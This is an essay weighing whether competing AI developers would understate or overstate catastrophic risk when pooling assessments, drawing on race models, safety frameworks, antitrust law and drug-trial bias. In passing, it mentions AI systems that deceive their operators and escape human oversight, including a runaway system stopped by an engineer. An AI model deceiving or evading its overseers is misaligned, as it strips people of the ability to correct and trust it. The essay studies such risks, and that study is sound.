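# Would competing AI developers understate or overstate catastrophic risk when they pool their assessments?

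## What a pooled risk assessment is, and what counts as misreporting

A pooled risk assessment is a single estimate of how likely a planned step is to cause a catastrophe, made by combining the separate estimates of several parties. In artificial intelligence (AI), the parties would be the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The step would be releasing a new model or starting a training run. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes catastrophic risks that include help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the loss of human oversight over systems that deceive their operators.

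Developers now mostly judge their own models and decide alone. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy. A pool of developers could fill part of that gap. But every member would gain or lose from the pool's decisions, so each would have a reason to understate or overstate the risk.

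### Why developers might pool

The main argument for pooling applies even to developers with no selfish motive. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group in which any member can take a step alone and the consequences fall on everybody. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. The step then happens whenever the most optimistic member favours it, even if all the others think it harmful. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

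Suppose that five developers could each release a model that would do great harm, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one of them releases. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%. In general, if each of N actors independently errs with probability p, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the size of the actors' errors. In their model, if the true value of an action is one standard deviation of error below zero, four actors are enough to make the chance that someone takes it about one half.

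The 41% figure assumes that developers' errors are independent. Developers who use the same benchmarks and read the same research would tend to make the same errors, and if their errors coincided perfectly, the figure would drop to 10%. The number for any group of AI companies presumably lies between the two, but nobody has measured it.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss several remedies. The members can share their data and reasoning. Each can also raise its own threshold for acting, to allow for the chance that it is the group's most optimistic judge. In one version of their model, a lone actor should go ahead at any estimate above zero, but an actor in a group of four should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero. The members can also leave the decision to the group. A majority vote in effect follows the median judgement, which a single extreme opinion cannot move far, and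 in calculations with five actors it came close to the result an all-knowing judge would reach. In a precedent from biology, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety together, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

Giving each member a veto would not solve the problem, because the most pessimistic member would then decide. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe release harmful, a veto rule would block that release 41% of the time.

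The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the case for conformity, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding this. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied prevailing opinion. Bostrom and colleagues reply that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, and that the curse may just have happened to bring them closer to the right level of boldness. The historical record is still weak evidence about catastrophe, because it contains only steps that humanity survived.

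### How the pool works

In the simplest kind of pool, each developer reports a probability that a given step will cause a catastrophe, and a fixed rule combines the reports. If the result exceeds a set level, called the pool threshold, the step must wait. This decision is called a hold.

The combining rule determines how much one developer can change the result by misreporting. Suppose the threshold for holding a step is 5% and five developers report risks of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 12%. The average is 4%, so the step goes ahead. If the most worried developer had reported 20% instead of 12%, the average would have been 5.6% and the step would have been held. With a median rule, the pooled figure is 2% in both cases, so the step goes ahead. If the rule uses the highest report, the step is held in both cases.

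A developer also has a private cutoff, the probability above which it would itself prefer a hold. It can have an incentive to misreport when this cutoff differs from the pool threshold. For example, a developer that puts the risk at 6% and would accept up to 10% wants the step to go ahead, but under a 5% threshold its honest report makes a hold more likely.

Such a pool might have to decide whether to delay the reporting developer's own release, delay a rival's, or pause all members' work. A developer reporting on its own model knows more about it than anyone else in the pool and stands to lose from a delay. When it reports on a rival's model, it has to rely on what the rival discloses, and it loses nothing directly if the release is delayed. A pause for all would harm some members more than others, and the estimate behind it has to cover the whole field. Bostrom and colleagues leave these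 differences out of their model of the unilateralist's curse, because they assume that everyone aims at the common good and that the value of a step does not depend on who takes it.

Who belongs to the pool can bias the result even if every member reports honestly. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to take a step excludes people who could have acquired the ability but stopped because they judged the step a bad idea. A pool of frontier developers may likewise exclude the companies and researchers most alarmed by the technology, because they never built it. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt whether a party that intends to go ahead regardless of the outcome should have a vote.

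### Misreporting is a gap between report and belief

A developer's private belief is the probability of catastrophe that it would give if nothing depended on its answer. A developer understates the risk if it reports a lower figure than this, and overstates it if it reports a higher one, regardless of the true risk. For example, a developer that believes the risk is 10% but reports 2% has understated it, even if 2% is correct. An honest report can also be wrong, as when a developer believes and reports 2% but the true risk is 10%.

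Misreporting has to mean reporting a risk different from the one the developer believes, because an incentive to shade a report affects the gap between the two. Nobody can look up the true probability of a catastrophe that has not happened, and judging reports against it would count honest forecasters as misreporting whenever their estimates were wrong. However, outsiders cannot observe a developer's belief either. People within a company may also disagree, with safety researchers putting the risk at 8% and sales staff at 1%. The firm's "private belief" is therefore an idealisation, roughly the figure its leadership would act on if it could keep that figure to itself.

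Honest error and motivated belief can both look like misreporting from outside. In honest error, the developer reports what it believes and is wrong. In motivated belief, people whose income depends on a release may persuade themselves that the risk is 1% and then report 1% in good faith. They have not misreported under the definition, although the pool receives the same low number that a liar would have sent. The remedy differs, because a penalty for false statements won't deter someone who is sincere, but an outside test may still correct the figure.

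The last is openly declared precaution. A developer may announce that it "cannot rule out" that a model has some dangerous ability and will treat the model as if it does. This describes how the developer handles uncertainty, and the developer could privately put the probability at 3% or at 60%. As long as the developer makes clear that it is acting as a precaution, the statement is not an overstatement, even if other members of the pool misread it as reporting a high probability.

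### Four ways to shade a report

The plainest way is to change the stated number. A developer that believes 6% writes 2%.

A developer can also shade its report through the tests it chooses and the effort it puts into them. In "evaluator shopping", for example, a company picks the most lenient auditor. Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent this, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If a developer avoids a harder test because it expects a bad result, that expectation is part of its private belief even though it never ran the test, so a report based on the easy test alone is too low.

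Selective disclosure means omitting some results without changing the tests. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, want developers to report near misses as well as actual harms, and note that existing incident databases cover only the harms. Without writing anything false, a developer could list every incident that caused harm and omit the one in which an engineer stopped a runaway system before it did any damage.

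The last way to misreport is to move a category boundary. A developer asked for the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack can count only attacks that black out a whole country, and so report a much lower figure than a developer who counts any attack that does billions of dollars of damage. Such boundaries are often unclear even to people acting in good faith. Kolt and colleagues sort information into development, risks and mitigations, but do not draw precise lines between these categories because some facts belong to more than one.

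All four methods can also overstate risk. A developer that wants a hold can inflate its estimate, commission an unusually harsh test, share one alarming transcript out of thousands, or widen the definition of a catastrophe. Only the first is a lie in the ordinary sense. The other three can mislead a pool with true statements, which makes them harder to prove and punish.

### What exists as of December 2026

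Developers already share some safety information, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members Felstead's 2025 paper lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement between its members in March 2025, but Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. Kolt and colleagues have a proposal, not yet implemented, for sharing information closer to what a pool would need. Developers would send their risk assessments to government and to one another, and only those that contributed would receive anything.

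Other arrangements give outsiders information about a single company. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York law requires frontier developers to publish test summaries, safety frameworks and system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks). Embedding evaluators goes further, by giving outside assessors lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He would have them check safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

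The broadest joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly, establish safety standards and set up four layers of control. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) summarises these as monitoring during training and deployment, internal teams that check the monitoring, third-party auditors, and an independent committee of each company's board. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

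None of these arrangements combines several developers' probability estimates into a decision that binds any of them. Companies share information through the forum but still decide separately, the evaluators assess one company at a time, and under the accord each firm's own board keeps the power to enforce a remedy.

Antitrust law makes closer cooperation between developers risky, at least in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without hearing the justification. Felstead argues that a pact not to release models has the form of an agreement to limit output, and the commitments, checks and penalties that would make it effective would also prove that it exists. Safety is not a sure defence either, because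 the Supreme Court rejected it when a society of engineers used it to defend a ban on competitive bidding.

A developer's antitrust risk depends on how the arrangement is designed. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others with similar models then pause too. If every company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal pact carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a common auditor fall in between. By the same reasoning, a pool that only published its risk estimate would be legally safer than one that could order a pause, though even the reports might cause legal problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts exchanging technical threat data, which a 2014 policy statement treats as unlikely to raise concern, with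 discussing model capabilities and release timing, which is much riskier. A report on the risk of a coming release would almost certainly have to cover both capabilities and timing.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, answered that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", a reference to rules whose cost established firms can bear more easily than challengers. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division was milder and offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. Private plaintiffs can sue without waiting for official guidance, and by 21 September 2026 a lawsuit was accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI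 and Google of an illegal agreement to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still carried a debate over whether safety cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from the agencies.

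## The case that developers would understate risk to protect their own releases

If the pool delays a release, the developer loses revenue at once and its rivals gain time to catch up. If the release goes ahead and causes a catastrophe, most of the damage falls on people with no stake in the company. The developer also knows its own model better than the other members do, so they would struggle to show that its estimate is too low. According to this argument, a developer would therefore report less risk than it believes.

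### From harm to others to a low report

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a release would earn a developer $2 billion and give its customers another $3 billion in benefits. A catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion, but the developer can lose only what the company is worth, say $100 billion. The release is worthwhile for society if the risk is below 0.5%, because 0.5% of $1 trillion equals the $5 billion in total benefits. The developer comes out ahead at any risk below about 2%, because 2% of the $100 billion it could lose equals the $2 billion it would earn.

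So far this explains only why a developer would take too much risk. A developer has a reason to understate the risk when the pool's threshold for holding a release is stricter than its private cutoff and its own estimate falls between the two, here between 0.5% and 2%. A developer that believes the risk is 3% would want to hold the release anyway. If the pool averages its members' estimates, a developer whose estimate is below the threshold might also understate the risk to offset a more worried member.

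In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic acknowledges that safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

Even a model's maker may not know how dangerous it is, so the premise about private knowledge needs qualifying. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards while the company was still unsure whether the model required them. In a February post, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive,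 partly because more powerful models appear before such trials finish.

Such ambiguity makes understatement easier. If the same evidence could support an estimate of 1% or 10%, a developer can report 1% and nobody can prove that it believes otherwise. Anthropic responded to the doubt by adding the safeguards as a precaution, so ambiguity does not always lead a company to the convenient answer. But Anthropic also judged the cost of those safeguards reasonable and still sold the model, which was an easier test of its caution than holding back the release would have been.

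A developer's private knowledge also gives it more influence than its share of the average. If five developers average their estimates, one that reports 2% instead of 6% lowers the result by only 0.8 percentage points. But if the other four rely on test results that this developer selected, and each lowers its estimate by 4 points too, the result falls by 4 points.

The Manhattan Project is an early case of developers setting their own limit on a catastrophic risk and estimating that risk themselves. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that some of the project's physicists feared an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance of destroying the earth exceeded about three in a million. The calculation came out slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn calls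 that precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model of the explosion. Nothing suggests that they deliberately lowered the figure, and the atmosphere did not ignite. But the model was so uncertain that a small change in assumptions could have put the estimate on either side of the limit.

### Why a close race makes it worse

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Enmity, e, is 0 for a team that does not care who wins and 1 for a team that considers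 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.6, the chance falls to 40%. These figures depend on the model's artificial scales, but they show that the leader takes more risk when its lead is narrow.

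When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the leader's margin tends to shrink as teams join. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance with two teams is 50%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capabilities can itself increase the danger. This is a problem for a pool, because its members would learn about one another's progress from the risk reports. But when enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than capability, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own.

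The model covers only precautions, but the same pressure should affect reports. A developer that cut its precautions because a rival was close would have to tell the pool that its system had become riskier. A hold on its release could then give the rival the lead that the cuts were meant to protect. A close race thus tends to make systems riskier and give developers more reason to hide the risk.

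Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025, goes further. It claims that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to go first. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy an advanced system worth V to the winner. Deployment costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is not, each player suffers a loss of D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

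- for the player that deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the player that waits, −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. Subtracting the second from the first removes it and leaves πV − I, so going first is better than waiting whenever V is greater than I/π. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

For example, if I is 10, π is 0.9 and D is 1,000, each player prefers to go first once the system is worth more than about 11, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the system is worth more than about 122. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where each player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If D rises to 10,000, the lower limit stays at about 11 and the upper one rises to about 1,122, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without making either player wait.

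The cancellation holds only if both players would lose the same amount in a catastrophe, the system is equally dangerous whoever builds it, and the rival will deploy if the first player waits. Tan makes the last assumption because the model describes a race already under way. Tan contrasts this model with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players decide beforehand whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

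The last assumption limits how well the model applies to a pool. The model fits a hold on one developer well if a rival outside the pool can release an equally dangerous system anyway. If the hold stopped every serious competitor, waiting would prevent the catastrophe and D would matter again.

Tan also drops the assumption that the systems are equally dangerous. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has 80%. With D at 1,000, the developer gains an extra 100 by going first, because keeping the rival out reduces the expected loss by that amount. It would then deploy even if the system earned it nothing. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. This reasoning suggests that a developer might understate its risk out of concern for the public, if it believes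 that holding back its release would let a more careless rival win.

### How written policy can lower a stated risk

A developer can also openly lower its risk figure by reporting marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline, instead of absolute risk, the model's total risk. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but they question using a competitor's model as the baseline. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 made this comparison, explicitly or implicitly.

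| Company | Framework in force in October 2025 | Role of other models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025, since replaced | May lower safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Must then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust safeguards after rigorously confirming that a rival lacks comparable ones. Must announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
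| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | Rates a model critical only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers how much help a model gives beyond available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers how much help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools |

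The first three frameworks in the table describe relaxing a protection, while the others build the comparison into how they measure danger. Taken literally, Meta's definition means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model would count as critical, because the threat would exist even if only the other had been released. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

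Suppose a model has a 4% chance of contributing to a catastrophe but adds only 0.2 percentage points to the total risk because similar models are already available. A developer that reports a marginal risk of 0.2% is being accurate. If five developers each do this, using the others' models as the baseline, the pooled figure is 0.2% and the 4% appears in none of the reports. The developers have understated the risk only if they were asked for absolute risk and did not label their figures as marginal.

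Developers can reasonably argue that if a terrorist can already use an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, holding back a second one may prevent very little. Williams and colleagues reply that the terrorist may not know about the first model, may find it hard to switch to, or may gain from using both. The developers' argument is weaker still for accidents, because their number grows with the number of users, and for loss of control, because two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping control carry roughly twice the risk of one.

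A developer must also judge its rival's model with limited information, so it may overestimate the model's capabilities or miss safeguards that the rival keeps secret. Both errors make the developer's own marginal risk look smaller, and Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure could make them more likely. Their evidence comes from the text of the frameworks, so it shows what companies allow themselves to do, but not how often they do it.

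Anthropic has since tied its commitments more closely to its competitors' behaviour. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risk below acceptable levels. The exception for rivals, shown in the table, already qualified that promise. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It explained that the evidence of danger was too ambiguous to persuade others, that the political climate was unfavourable to regulation, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a company to achieve alone.

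Under the July 2026 text, Anthropic commits to delaying development or deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. The first applies when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when all relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic will then delay until its protection matches or exceeds theirs. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to.

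Anthropic's commitment that depends on a lead closely matches Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. It is good evidence for the premise that developers think holding back a release alone would put them at a disadvantage, but much weaker evidence that they would hide risk to avoid doing so, because Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons.

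The new reporting rules also discourage Anthropic from hiding marginal risk figures. The company must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. In other cases, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the work goes ahead. External review is required when the public version of a report on a highly capable model omits important information, or when the trust requests it. For most reports, the people who approve the risk estimate would therefore also bear the consequences of pausing the work.

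### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine has much better data on what happens when companies assess their own products. Pharmaceutical companies fund many of the trials that determine whether doctors use their drugs, and researchers can compare those trials with independently funded ones. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. It covered 75 papers, which compared more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

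Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies reported that the product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51), but their conclusions agreed with their own results only 0.83 times as often. Cochrane rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

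Poor technique does not seem to explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference in several standard safeguards against bias, such as how studies assigned patients to treatments. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The review attributes the gap to an industry bias that the standard checks do not detect. A sponsor might, for instance, compare its drug with a weak rival and then run the trial properly. A developer could similarly choose an easy safety test, and an auditor who checked only whether the developer ran it properly would miss the problem.

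However, the review is least informative about harms, which are the subject of a pooled risk assessment. Only four papers compared how sponsored and independent studies reported them. The estimated ratio was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the data fit a large difference in either direction. Cochrane rated this evidence as very low in quality. Companies may also choose to test drugs that are more likely to work, which would produce some favourable results without any bias. Drug trials support the general claim that a financial interest tilts published findings, but they cannot be used to estimate how far an AI developer would understate the probability of a catastrophe.

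### Objections and replies

One objection is that a catastrophe would also harm developers' staff and shareholders, and an extreme one would destroy the company itself. Polborn tested a version of this objection with a model in which players may fear catastrophe far more than they value winning. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and the least restricted technology determines everyone's chance of catastrophe. A player that is stricter than its most reckless rival therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, and the player that most values winning determines which levels are sustainable. If a small technical advantage nearly decides the contest, every player abandons restrictions, even when the prize is tiny compared with the harm.

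In this model, the danger can be greatest with two rivals. When the prize is small relative to the catastrophe, the benefit from loosening restrictions with N players is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 with two players and 0.16 with five. Armstrong and colleagues mostly found that more teams increase the danger, because in their model extra teams shrink the leader's margin. It is therefore unclear from theory whether a larger pool would face more or less temptation. Both models suggest that fear of catastrophe is a poor safeguard while rivals remain free to continue, though it should work better if a hold binds them all.

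Another objection is that courts would make developers pay for the harm they cause. Tan shows that liability can restore caution, because a penalty that only the deploying player pays does not cancel out. To match what would be best for both players together, the penalty would have to be 2D, twice the loss each suffers. Tan concedes that no company could pay this for a global catastrophe and that there might be no court left to collect it. Tan proposes making developers deposit money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. A smaller deposit would still help, particularly against disasters that society survives.

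Liability could even encourage low reports. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that recognises a risk, and later weakens its safeguards because a rival did, would struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. By the same reasoning, a written risk estimate of 6% could become evidence against the developer that made it. A court would presumably be harsher still on a developer that privately recorded 6% and reported 2%. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore deter a developer from lying about its estimate, but also give it a reason to avoid the test that would have produced a higher one.

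Fear of losing customers gives AI companies a stronger reason to be honest about everyday faults than about catastrophic risk. Williams and colleagues accept that a safety record can earn a "trust premium" by attracting clients, partners and skilled staff, and can protect a company's reputation after an incident. But while customers notice when a model gives wrong answers or leaks data, they have almost no way to check whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 6%. Before a disaster, a developer that honestly reports 6% may look less safe to them than a rival that believes 6% and reports 1%. Reputation would be a more reliable incentive for honesty if outsiders could compare the developer's report with the evidence behind it.

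## The case that developers would overstate risk to slow rivals or shape regulation

Developers can also benefit from overstating risk. When they pool assessments of a competitor's release, a developer that inflates its estimate loses nothing if the release is delayed and may gain months on that competitor. A high estimate can also help to justify laws that small firms struggle to obey, or make a developer's own product sound more powerful than it is. These motives apply to different companies and would lead to different behaviour, though critics of AI companies often treat them as one.

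### Three motives for a high report

A close follower may want to pause the developer ahead of it. Suppose the follower believes the leader's new model carries a 3% risk, and the other four members of the pool honestly report 3%. If the pool averages the reports and pauses any model rated above 5%, the follower has to report more than 13% to trigger a pause. If the pool uses the median, the follower can't trigger one alone, whatever it reports. If followers act on this motive, alarm should come mainly from them, concern systems more capable than their own, and fade if they take the lead. They would ask for a pause at the current frontier and show less interest in permanent rules that they would have to obey themselves.

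An established company may instead want regulation that protects it from smaller competitors. It would then give high risk estimates for a whole class of systems, particularly cheap ones that anybody can download, and support licences, audits and reporting duties. To avoid delaying its own release, it would say that the technology is dangerous but that its own model is well controlled.

A developer may also exaggerate risk to advertise. By claiming that its model could shut down a power grid, it signals to customers and investors that the model is very capable. A developer with this motive would make dramatic public statements about its latest system, probably timed to a launch or fundraising. But the motive gives it no reason to inflate a confidential report to the pool, which no customer would read. It might instead understate the risk there, because a high figure could delay the launch.

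### How a costly rule can be profitable

Companies usually complain about the cost of regulation, but one might exaggerate a danger to get more of it if the rules would raise its competitors' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gives an explanation of this strategy that economists still use. A firm can weaken its competitors by cutting its prices until they give up, but it loses money while it waits, and a large firm loses money faster than its smaller victims. Raising the competitors' costs is cheaper. They quickly reduce their output, so the firm can charge more or take their customers, and it profits even if none of them leaves the market. For example, a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

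Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. Each small firm keeps producing until the cost of one more unit equals the price. A rule that makes each unit more expensive for the small firms to produce reduces their output and pushes the price up. The dominant firm gains if, at its existing output, the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

Suppose customers buy one unit less, and the small firms together offer one unit more, whenever the price rises by $1. A rule that adds $4 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by $2. If the rule adds $1 to the dominant firm's own cost per unit, that firm earns an extra $1 on each unit it sells, but if the rule adds $3, the firm loses $1 per unit and would oppose it. The dominant firm gains most when customers have few alternatives. If they bought the same amount at any price, the price would rise by the full $4.

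Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $50 million a year on audits, security and reporting. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and half the revenue of one with $100 million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concerns variable costs, which grow with output. This cost is fixed at $50 million however much a company sells, so a small developer that survives has no reason to cut its output. The law protects the large company by driving small ones out of business or deterring them from starting.

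In the example, an extra $50 million is unlikely to deter a company that can spend $1 billion on training a single model. It would mainly burden companies that build smaller models or adapt free ones. Such a moat would therefore do little for a leader worried about its closest rival.

Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained how costly rules win political support. When he reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose the expensive ones and occasionally feared he would get rid of them. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day.

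Yandle added in his 1999 follow-up, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, that bootleggers also care about the details of a law. They want to limit competition, not consumption, so they would not support a ban on Sunday drinking. Exemptions for existing producers and stricter standards for new plants than for old ones are signs of their influence. The equivalent in a pool would be a rule that could hold back new models but exempted equally dangerous ones already on the market.

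In Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists, the bootlegger never has to claim that alcohol is harmful, because the Baptists do. The theory therefore explains why a company might welcome a strict rule, but not why it would exaggerate the danger. Exaggerating helps the company when nobody else is warning of the danger loudly enough, or when its own estimate counts towards the decision, as it would in a pool.

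### The accusations against AI companies

In September 2026, David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied "go ahead" after Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier" and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. In the post, which Townhall (2026) reproduces, Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down without anybody's permission because they have a duopoly on the most capable models and claim that their lead is widening. In his view, they do not need an antitrust exemption that would let them form a cartel, an approval process that overrides product liability, or evaluators to police competitors that are not at the frontier.

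Sacks also gave commercial reasons for slowing down. Both companies could face huge liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers prefer models that behave predictably. If the two companies refused to slow down without new rules, he would take their warnings as a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. He objected to the conditions they attach to slowing down, but he did not claim that the risk is lower than they say, and he conceded that he does not see what they see in their laboratories.

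The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants. It suggests that the real target of those rules may be open models, such as the low-cost ones from China, which threaten the business of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that an agreement with China would also reduce that competition.

The article also suggests a motive that does not require any member of the pool to fall behind. Training new models is so expensive that the leading companies struggle to make a profit, and a joint slowdown would let them all spend less without fear that a rival would overtake them. Several developers could therefore overstate risk together when the pool considers a pause for everyone. This would work only if something kept outsiders from catching up during the pause. The article has no evidence that Amodei privately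 believes the risk is lower than he says, and it acknowledges that some of his intentions may be benevolent. Its case rests on who would benefit, but a measure that benefits Anthropic could still be a response to a real danger.

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making, makes the opposite accusation, that the companies want less regulation. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published in April, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts them with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, and with the nuclear industry, which always played down the risk of a catastrophe. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to speculative future threats, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small and presents the companies as the only ones able to control their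 creations.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events. In March 2023 some technology executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Some months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. These events fit his explanation, but they also fit the possibility that the executives were sincerely worried and unwilling to stop alone. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives more likely noticed how well the message worked than agreed on a plan. A developer with this motive would overstate catastrophic risk in public and understate everyday harms. It might join a pool to head off legislation, but it would not want the pool to contain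 any assessments.

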